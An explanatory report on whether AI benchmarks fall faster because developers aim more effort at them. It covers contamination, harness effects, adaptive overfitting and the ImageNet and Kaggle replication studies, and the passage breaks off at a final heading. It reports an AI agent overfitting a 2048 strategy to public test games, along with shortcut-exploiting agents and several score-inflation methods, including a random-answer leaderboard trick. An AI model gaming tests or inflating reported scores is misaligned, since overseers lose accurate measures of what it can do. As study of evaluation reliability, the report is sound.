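# Do AI benchmarks fall faster because more effort is aimed at them?

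## What has to be explained, and the rival explanations

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, supported improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade, according to Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Benchmarks for today's language models often go from hard to solved within months. One explanation is that the models' general capability, which raises their scores across many tasks, now grows faster. Another is that developers aim far more effort at a few headline tests than they used to, so scores on those tests improve more than the models' other abilities. Both can be true, and the question is how much of the speed each explains.

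FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can occupy experts for weeks, went from hard to solved in about a year. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reported in its post *FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro held the record with 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98% for that model. These scores are not from quite the same test, because a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

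ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the system has to work out by playing, came out in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, according to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* on the technology news site TNW. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% under the same conditions, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that the same two models scored 78.5% and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench.

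*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) covers 52 benchmarks. At least one model family had reached 80% on 27 of them, including nearly all those released before 2025. That pattern doesn't show that progress has sped up, because models have had more time to improve on older benchmarks and would be more likely to have reached 80% on them even at a constant pace.

### The terms

Hardt describes benchmarking as a simple trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do what they like with the first, and rank their models on the second. A leaderboard is a public ranking by benchmark score or user votes, and it can include different kinds of systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, distinguishes general-purpose language models from systems that contestants built for its prize competitions.

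A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an index that compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the statistical error of that gap. On this index, 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. However, the index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models bunched together at 40% would also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call that condition stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it.

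A harness is the software, prompts and tools around a model during a test, and it can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW pointed out that it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI had already described the effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Many reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness. TNW acknowledged that it had done this too.

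A held-out set consists of test items that the benchmark's owner keeps from developers to check whether a score carries over to unseen items. For the original FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that benchmarks with private test data saturate later, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied had private test data, too few for a firm conclusion.

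Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Filters that search for matching strings catch only some of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists the other known routes, including paraphrased items and near-duplicates. Developers can also pass test information to a system without putting it in the training data, by repeatedly querying the same held-out set and adjusting the system in response to the scores. Gains that arise this way and disappear on a fresh test set are called adaptive overfitting.

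Training on the test task is different. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define it as any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training, without the test items themselves. A developer may add question-and-answer templates to the training text, or choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

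*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a project to train models for long command-line tasks, compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check guards against contamination but not against training on the test task, because an entirely new exercise can still be of the same kind as those in a benchmark.

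### Three sources of a rising score

Most readers of a leaderboard attribute rising scores to general capability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models how growing capability makes a benchmark less informative. The items have a fixed spread of difficulty, and improving models solve the easy ones first, which leaves fewer and fewer items that separate one good model from another. This can happen even if nobody aims at the benchmark. Evaluators outside the laboratories have also found evidence that capabilities are growing fast. For example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

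Scores also rise when models gain skills specific to the benchmark, such as familiarity with its question format, its common topics and the form of answer it requires. Hardt compares this to cramming for an exam. A weaker student who prepared can beat a stronger one who did not, so you can't tell from their marks alone which student is stronger.

Published scores can also rise because of artefacts, without any gain in skill. These include leaked test items and selective reporting, in which a developer tries several versions or several tests and publishes the flattering results. Differences in test conditions can also raise scores unintentionally. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons why OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores differed from Epoch AI's measurements: a more powerful harness, more computation per answer, or a different subset of the problems (180 in one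 version against 290 in another).

Targeting, meaning any choice in training, selection or test set-up made to raise the score on a particular benchmark or on tasks of its kind, can contribute to all three sources. It can produce real progress. Developers who train a model on programming exercises, for example, may get a model that programs better. Hardt notes that years of competition on ImageNet produced methods whose ranking held up on many other datasets, although their accuracy figures did not carry over. How much real progress targeting brings depends on transfer, the extent to which training for one benchmark improves performance on other tasks.

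Some observers think benchmark gains transfer poorly to real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that, between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade. That part would exist even if no developer had aimed at a benchmark, so a gap between test scores and real work is by itself weak evidence of targeting.

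### A model with a term for targeting

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a common scale by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability raises a model's score from near 0 to near 100%.

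Targeting needs one more term:

score = σ(α(C + T − D))

This report adds the term T to Ho and colleagues' formula. T is the benefit of targeting that shows up on this benchmark and not elsewhere. Targeting that improves a model at everything raises C instead.

On their scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At that rate, the best score on a benchmark with α = 4, an assumed value, would take 19.5 months to climb from 20% to 90%. The quantity inside σ has to rise by 3.58, from ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and dividing by 4 converts this to 0.90 units. The table varies one assumption at a time.

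| Assumption | Growth of C + T per year | Months until the score reaches 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C grows alone, from a score of 20% | 0.55 | 19.5 |
| C grows 0.30 units a year faster | 0.85 | 12.6 |
| T grows by 0.30 units a year | 0.85 | 12.6 |
| T rises once, by 0.12 units | 0.55 and a single step | 16.9 |
| The benchmark starts at 50% | 0.55 | 12.0 |
| The slope α is 8 | 0.55 | 9.8 |

An extra 0.30 units a year shortens the benchmark's life by the same seven months whether it comes from capability (C) or targeting (T), because only their sum affects the score. We therefore can't tell from lifetimes alone which of the two makes benchmarks fall faster.

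In the bottom two rows, a benchmark falls quickly without any change in the models, because its designers made it too easy or too uniform. For this reason, Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 both started low, so these benchmarks did not fall because they were too easy at the start.

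A one-off rise in T of 0.12 units shortens a benchmark's lifetime by 2.6 months. Ho and colleagues found a gap of that size between benchmarks that laboratories report and benchmarks they do not, though it was not statistically significant. If every new benchmark gets the same rise, every lifetime is 2.6 months shorter, but each benchmark lasts as long as the one before. A constant amount of targeting can't explain lifetimes that keep shrinking. Targeting can explain them only if T grows from one benchmark to the next or developers start earlier. Starting earlier matters because a rise in the benchmark's first months saves the full 2.6 months, while one that comes after the score has passed 90% saves nothing. But once developers start on the day of release, they can hardly gain more time this way.

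Capability does seem to have sped up. Ho and colleagues estimate that C grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. With α = 4, that change alone would cut the time scores take to rise from 20% to 90% from 30.5 months to 15.6, without any targeting. I would not rely too heavily on this finding, because their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. They also estimate C from benchmark scores, so targeting that raised scores on most of the 38 benchmarks together would look like capability. They excluded systems built around a single benchmark, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

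### Four predictions of the targeting explanation

To separate C from T, we need a comparison in which T differs and C does not. If targeting explains much of the speed at which benchmarks fall, four such comparisons should have particular results.

If contamination or adaptive overfitting has inflated scores, they should drop on a fresh copy of the test, with new items of the same kind and difficulty. The size of the drop depends on the model's original score. With α = 4, losing 0.12 units of T lowers a model's score by about 12 percentage points if it started at 50%, but only about 5 if it started at 90%, so most of the effect is hidden when a benchmark is near saturation. The new items may also be harder by accident, which would lower every model's score. A change in the ranking is stronger evidence, because contamination and overfitting inflate some models' scores more than others. A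 fresh copy can't reveal the effect of training on the test task, which helps just as much with the new items as with the old.

That kind of preparation requires a different comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues devised one that gives every model the same generous amount of practice on the task before the test. Newer models' lead should vanish if it came from more practice, and survive if it came from greater capability.

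If targeted effort makes benchmarks fall faster, a model that scores as a C of 2.6 on the tests its developer targeted should score lower on tests of similar difficulty that the developer ignored. It is hard to tell which tests a developer targeted, because laboratories seldom disclose what they trained for. The benchmarks they report are a rough substitute, since they may report a test simply because their model happened to do well on it.

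Finally, neglected benchmarks should fall later than popular ones of the same difficulty and age. Akhtar and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Once they controlled for age, neither citations (correlation 0.22, p = 0.12) nor the number of appearances in developers' technical reports (0.05, p = 0.73) was significantly associated with saturation. But they drew their sample mainly from highly cited benchmarks and from those that had appeared in at least five developers' reports, so it was poorly suited to testing the effect of neglect.

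## How much effort is now aimed at a few benchmarks

Effort aimed at benchmarks can explain why they fall faster and faster only if that effort grows or starts earlier with each new benchmark. The hours spent on a particular benchmark are hard to count, so the evidence has to come from indirect measures: the number of researchers and papers, the range of tests they use, and the supply of training tasks that resemble those tests.

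### Researchers and papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had 1,452 attendees in 2011. In 2025 its main track alone had 20,518 reviewers, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to that track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, growing about 18% a year and doubling roughly every four years.

Conference submissions kept growing in 2026. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, received 16,092 submissions, 24% more than in 2025 and over twice as many as five years earlier, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). ICLR (2026), another leading machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and called this a significant increase. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, well up on the year before.

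Adding these figures together would count some papers more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. The figures also cover the whole field, and most of its papers do not try to raise a score on a headline benchmark. NeurIPS notes that its authors now have backgrounds ranging from statistical physics to psychology.

The field's growth is also too small to explain by itself why benchmarks fall faster. NeurIPS submissions rose 2.3-fold in five years. If progress on a benchmark sped up in proportion to the number of papers, a benchmark that would have lasted ten years would last a little over four. That assumption is generous, because researchers duplicate each other's work, yet FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only about one year. Either effort per benchmark grew much faster than the field did, or more capable models explain much of the change.

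### More benchmarks, but a short list that counts

The number of benchmarks has grown too. Submissions to the NeurIPS conference's track for papers that introduce datasets and benchmarks roughly doubled in two years, from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to a summary of the conference's reports posted on the forum CSPaper by a user called root. If researchers spread their work evenly over all these benchmarks, the effort on each might well have fallen. The targeting explanation therefore depends on a few benchmarks attracting most of the effort.

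There is some evidence that AI benchmarks fall faster because more effort is aimed at them. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 technical reports and similar documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They required a benchmark to appear in at least five reports, and fewer than a third of the 190 reached their sample of 60, which also includes some later additions. That fraction overstates how concentrated the reporting is, because they also dropped benchmarks for other reasons, such as using images or lacking an up-to-date leaderboard.

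In a second search, they looked through 186 highly cited papers on evaluating language models and found only two suitable benchmarks that were not already in their collection. Academic researchers and companies therefore seem to pay attention to largely the same tests. But the data combine four years, so they don't show whether concentration increased during that time.

Benchmark scores also seem to reflect what developers choose to focus on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a large table of models and benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One component, to which every benchmark contributed positively, captured about half of the variation. The next was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating computers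 and badly at video and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps. If so, developers' focus explains some of the differences between scores, but much less than general capability does.

### Training tasks that resemble the tests

A reinforcement learning environment is a set of automatically scored tasks used to train a model. Epoch AI reports that developers are investing heavily in environments for particular industries, though it gives no amounts. It sees this as evidence that skills don't transfer freely between tasks, because developers would have less reason to pay for training on each task if training on one made a model better at everything. But it adds that the investment would also make sense if the training did transfer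 well.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, by researchers at Alibaba's mapping division AMAP and two Chinese universities, describes in detail how such tasks are made. The tasks require a model to work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Each has five parts:

- a written instruction
- a working computer environment with files and tools
- a reference solution
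- a hidden program that checks the result
- settings for running the task

The model receives only the instruction and the environment. The researchers took this format from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks on which they later tested their model.

AI agents build the tasks through a pipeline called TerminalHorizon. A planning agent picks a kind of professional work that the existing tasks don't cover, and a research agent reads documentation, code and reports of real faults in that area. A construction agent then builds the task, and an agent that wasn't involved in building it tries to solve it. The attempt is then reviewed for leaked answers, faulty scoring and steps that are too easy.

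One task, for example, was to calibrate data from a radio telescope. In the first version, the tools included routines that did the numerical fitting, and the agent testing the task passed by calling them. The construction agent removed the routines, so a new agent had to write the fitting method itself and correct it when the errors were too large. Once a task passes review, another agent can make it longer by adding requirements that depend on the earlier work.

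The researchers made 1,535 tasks in this way, across 25 professional fields. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task twice. An AI reviewer kept 2,852 of the 3,070 attempts, including failed ones that showed useful problem-solving. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, to imitate the attempts that were kept. This is supervised fine-tuning, but the hidden checking program means the same tasks could also be used for reinforcement learning.

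Screening for contamination found no 13-word sequence shared by a training task and a test item, and an AI reviewer judged that none of the 190 most similar pairs were versions of the same problem. Test items could still have been in the data used earlier to train Qwen or DeepSeek.

The tasks were also close practice for Terminal-Bench. They had the same format, and DeepSeek attempted them with the harness that the researchers later used for the test. Qwen's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6% to 55.8%.

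Some of that improvement carried over to other tests. The share of tasks Qwen completed on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%, and its score on VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel, rose from 20.5% to 31.8%. Gains in mathematics were smaller, the largest being 6.6 percentage points on the AIME 2025 competition, or two problems out of 30. In the previous section's formula, the training raised C, the model's capability at long tasks with tools, as well as T, the term for Terminal-Bench.

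### Fifteen projects for 89 tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares its model with models from at least 14 other projects that made training data for terminal work, all of which published papers between February and September 2026. Probably few benchmarks have attracted so many purpose-built training sets in eight months. The table shows each new record score among the listed models that used the same harness.

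| Model | Paper published in 2026 | Starting model | Recorded attempts used in training | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | February | Qwen3-32B | 490,500 | 27.4% |
| SkillSynth-32B | April | Qwen3-32B | 10,700 | 29.6% |
| Terminal-World-32B | May | Qwen3-32B | 5,700 | 31.5% |
| CLI-Universe-32B | June | Qwen3-32B | 6,000 | 33.4% |
| RST-27B | August | Qwen3.5-27B | 327,200 | 49.4% |
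| Terminal-Universe-27B | September | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | 52.8% |
| TerminalHorizon-27B | September or October | Qwen3.5-27B | 2,852 | 55.8% |

The record more than doubled, and the table lets us partly separate the reasons. From February to June, the record-setting teams all started from the same model, Qwen3-32B, and better training data raised the score by six points. Then they switched to Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 41.6% before any of this extra training, eight points above the best version of Qwen3-32B.

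So the new starting model mattered more than several months of work on training data for the old one. But not all of that gain should be credited to general capability, because Alibaba may have included terminal tasks in Qwen3.5's training. If so, some of the targeting happened before these projects began.

The table also shows that the amount of training data is a poor measure of effort. TerminalHorizon used less than a hundredth as many recorded attempts as RST and scored six points higher from the same starting model. Its attempts averaged 53 rounds of commands and responses, compared with about 11 for RST, and the agents put more work into each task.

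### Tuning the test set-up

Developers can also raise a score by adjusting how they run the test. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) examined four model launches from one week in September 2026. All four models had a published score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The scores are not directly comparable because the developers tested their models under different conditions.

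Google and Meta do say where they got their competitors' scores, mostly from public leaderboards and the competitors' own announcements. Marie sees nothing wrong with this if the conditions match. But a developer may try many settings for its new model and then compare the best result with an older score that a rival got with less effort. The announcements usually include too little detail about prompts, tools and harness for a reader to tell whether this happened. The harness alone can determine which model scores higher. Marie notes that the coding harness SWE-agent raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 percentage points.

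Some discrepancies make a developer's own model look worse. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench, while Meta, a competitor, reported 50.3%. One possible reason is that AutomationBench has two official scores: the share of tasks completed in full and the share of individual checks passed. In the TerminalHorizon tests, Qwen3.5-27B scored 5.5% on the first and 26.4% on the second. If Anthropic reported one score and Meta the other, that alone could explain the gap.

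OpenAI was unusually open about its set-up when it explained how two settings had tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores. Developers also have private evaluations, such as the internal OpenAI data that Naam used. A developer can use these to check whether a gain on a public test carries over to its own work, but outsiders seldom see the results.

### AI agents as research effort

Counts of researchers leave out the work that AI agents now do. The TerminalHorizon paper has nine authors, who say they developed the research questions, main ideas and methods without generative AI. Agents did most of the work after that, from researching and building the 1,535 tasks to trying them out.

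Agents can also work directly on raising a score. The same researchers gave two models up to 12 hours each to improve programs for several scored problems, then tested the final programs on hidden cases. One problem was to write a strategy for the number puzzle 2048. The agent could test its ideas on eight public games, and the hidden test used 16 others.

TerminalHorizon-27B used the full 12 hours. Its strategy averaged 65,085 points on the public games but only 38,626 on the hidden ones, 41% less. The original Qwen3.5-27B stopped after 1.3 hours, and its strategy's average fell by 23%, from 30,257 to 23,184. The agent that spent longer tuning to the public games had the larger drop on the hidden ones, as we would expect from adaptive overfitting. Still, its hidden score was two-thirds higher than the other agent's, so much of the improvement was real. Each agent had only one attempt and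 scores in 2048 depend heavily on luck, so this comparison is only an illustration.

Author counts understate the total work, but submission counts may overstate the human part of it. If language models make papers quicker to write, the number of submissions can grow faster than the human effort behind them. ICLR found that many submissions in 2026 cited publications that did not exist, a typical error of language models, and rejected the papers in which it confirmed this.

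Effort has clearly grown, and in terminal work a lot of it went to a single small benchmark. But that doesn't mean the effort made benchmarks fall faster. Progress may have attracted the effort, since researchers are drawn to problems on which models have started to improve. Investment could also drive both effort and progress, because the same money pays for larger models and for more people to work on them. To measure the effect of the extra effort on scores, we need cases in which many people tuned their systems to one test and someone later checked those systems on fresh data.

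## Years of competition on ImageNet and Kaggle test sets

In the 2010s, researchers spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures. Contestants on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, tuned their entries to public leaderboards. In 2019, two studies checked the results on data that nobody had received feedback on. They found much less adaptive overfitting than is theoretically possible, although both studies predate today's language models.

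### How repeated testing inflates a score

A team tests a system on a set of items and gets a score. Luck makes the score differ a little from the system's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items. The team changes the system, tests it again on the same items, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Some of the kept changes improve the system, while others only happen to suit those items. Over many rounds the lucky changes add up, and the score rises above the true accuracy. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) warned that a public score can keep improving this way while the model does not.

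The size of the error depends on whether the team uses earlier scores to choose its next system. If it fixes all k systems in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score will be within this distance of the true accuracy:

√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

For 1,000 systems, 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. With a million systems, it would be only 3.0 points, because the number of systems, k, is inside a logarithm.

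If the team does use earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k/n), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). With the same numbers, that is about 30 points.

A team could inflate its score this way without learning anything about the task. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the team submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50%, typically 0.4 points above or below. The team reverses every set that scored below 50%, so all 1,000 are slightly better than chance on this test, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The vote gets about 60% of the answers right, but on new questions it would get 50%. The inflation is 10 points, not the 30 or so that √(k/n) gives, because the formula is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

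### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether anything like this had happened by repeating the original procedures to build new test sets. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection its creators had used, and two of the researchers did the labelling.

For ImageNet, the researchers gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a particular object. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten images for each category, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

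Every model did worse on the new images. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (the best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
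| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The drop in accuracy on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress, but the ranking of models hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first to third, while ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet 64th. Newer models also tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, for example, grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most feedback to draw on.

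That growth makes the result look a little better than it is, because a harder test can widen the gap between two good models. The first section's logistic formula accounts for this. On its scale, 91% of the gain from AlexNet to PNASNet carried over to the new images, as did 87% of the gain from cuda-convnet to the best CIFAR-10 model. Overfitting could explain the tenth or so that was lost, but new images that varied more in difficulty than the originals would have the same effect.

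The ranking also can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score equally. To rule that out, we need to know why all the scores fell.

### Were the new images harder?

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. With only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, average accuracy fell by 3.2 points instead of 11.8. With the most frequently picked images in each category, it rose by 2.1 points. So the choice among correctly labelled photographs could shift the average by about 14 points.

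But the main test set was supposed to match the original in selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained that it probably didn't, because as few as ten workers had judged each image and the measured frequencies were therefore partly due to chance.

They compare this to flipping coins. Suppose one pile contains two-headed coins and another contains fair ones. You flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the two-headed ones, but they are still fair. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out unclear images, while the new pool from Flickr still contained many. A new image with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely than an original one to have got it by luck.

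Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the earlier measurements the new images had a slightly higher average. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop.

The two groups disagree about how well the first study controlled for difficulty, but neither attributes the drop mainly to overfitting. Even if overfitting accounted for 3.6 points of the newest models' scores and none of AlexNet's, it would explain only about a seventh of the improvement between them.

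### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The question of harder images largely doesn't arise in Kaggle competitions, because the site usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers for both without knowing which items are in which. They see only their public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the winner.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. When the test data is split randomly, public scores that are consistently higher than private ones are a sign of overfitting.

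The most popular of the 34 competitions received 35,247 submissions, and the public part of its test set had 249,344 items. The worst-case formula gives an error on the order of 38 points, yet public and private scores matched closely, even among the top 10% of submissions. In a competition run for the insurer Allstate, the formula gives 64 points, but the top submissions' public scores were only about one point too high. In a speech-recognition competition with only 3,171 public items, the top submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public part.

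There were some signs of mild overfitting. Large gaps between the two scores were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, and least common among each team's first attempts. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But with so many test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and many of the submissions probably came from similar models, which makes the statistical test less reliable.

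Five of the 34 competitions had large average gaps. The organisers of one confirmed that the two parts of its test set were not comparable. The other four had very little test data: one had 90 public items, another had 209 private items, a third had 100 private items, and the fourth took all its roughly 4,000 items from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of competitions, also picks out those with the largest gaps, but extreme cases don't show how common overfitting is.

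### Teams that tested too much

Most contestants were probably not trying to exploit the test set, so average results may understate what a determined team can do. In the Kaggle competition on the Higgs boson, which drew nearly 2,000 participants, Luboš Motl's team admitted to "playing" the public leaderboard by semi-automatically adjusting its model's settings. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private one. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results, which suggests that the drop was not only luck, though luck can change rankings when scores are close. The team still needed a good system to finish eighth in such a large field.

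The best-known case of excessive testing involved the Chinese technology company Baidu. ImageNet's test server allowed two submissions a week, or about 48 between November 2014 and May 2015. ImageNet's organisers (2015) found that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in that period, including more than 40 in five days.

The organisers explained that a team could use the extra tests to pick the best of many nearly identical systems, which would give it a small but potentially significant advantage. It could also use the test data to decide which methods to pursue. They asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for exceeding the limit, but after Baidu dismissed him he told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

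Under the two formulas, going from 48 submissions to 200 widens the margin of error by only 9% for systems fixed in advance, but doubles the error in the worst case. The organisers described the advantage as small, which suggests an effect nearer the 9% figure, but nobody in the studies above checked the Baidu system on a fresh test set.

### Why there was so little overfitting

One explanation is that researchers ignore most of the scores they get. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposed a leaderboard that gives feedback only when a new model beats the previous best by a set margin. This hides the small differences that the random-answers trick relies on. With k submissions and n test items, the error in the best score is then at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), according to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017). For a test set of 10,000 items, going from a thousand submissions to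 a million raises this bound by about 13%, while √(k/n) grows 32-fold.

Researchers may behave similarly without any such rule, by building on models that clearly beat the record and dropping the rest. When Blum and Hardt applied their method to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. The top 50 entries did slightly worse on the public part of the test set than on the private part, so the method had little overfitting to prevent.

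Another explanation is that the models were similar to each other. If two models get the same images right and wrong, testing the second gives a team little extra chance of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They calculated that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models, chosen in advance, with the same margin of error.

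ImageNet's many categories probably helped too. The random-answers trick works because reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, but with a thousand categories, ruling out one answer still leaves 999. Mania and colleagues think several of these explanations probably apply together, and the replications offer little evidence for choosing between them.

Hardt argues that the competition was useful because its rankings carried over to other datasets. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he describes a demanding test of this using ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The competition had therefore identified better ways to build image classifiers.

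### What carries over to language models

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase Quanta Magazine repeats in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put it online for everyone to use. The history of ImageNet and Kaggle suggests that repeated testing alone does little harm when the test set is large.

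Many of today's tests are small. For 15 models fixed in advance, the first formula gives a margin of 19 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 2.3 points for a thousand models on 10,000 items. This bound is cautious, and comparisons between models on the same tasks are more precise. But the reassuring ImageNet results came from a validation set of 50,000 images, and Kaggle's large gaps were mostly in competitions with very little test data.

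A bigger difference is the training data. ImageNet models usually learned from the same fixed training set, so a higher score generally meant a better method. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. Hardt warns in his essay that this can distort even the rankings of models, which had been the reliable part of benchmarking. A fresh test set would not reveal the problem, so he recommends the equal-practice comparison described in the first section.

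## MMLU, GSM8K and MATH scores when every model gets equal practice

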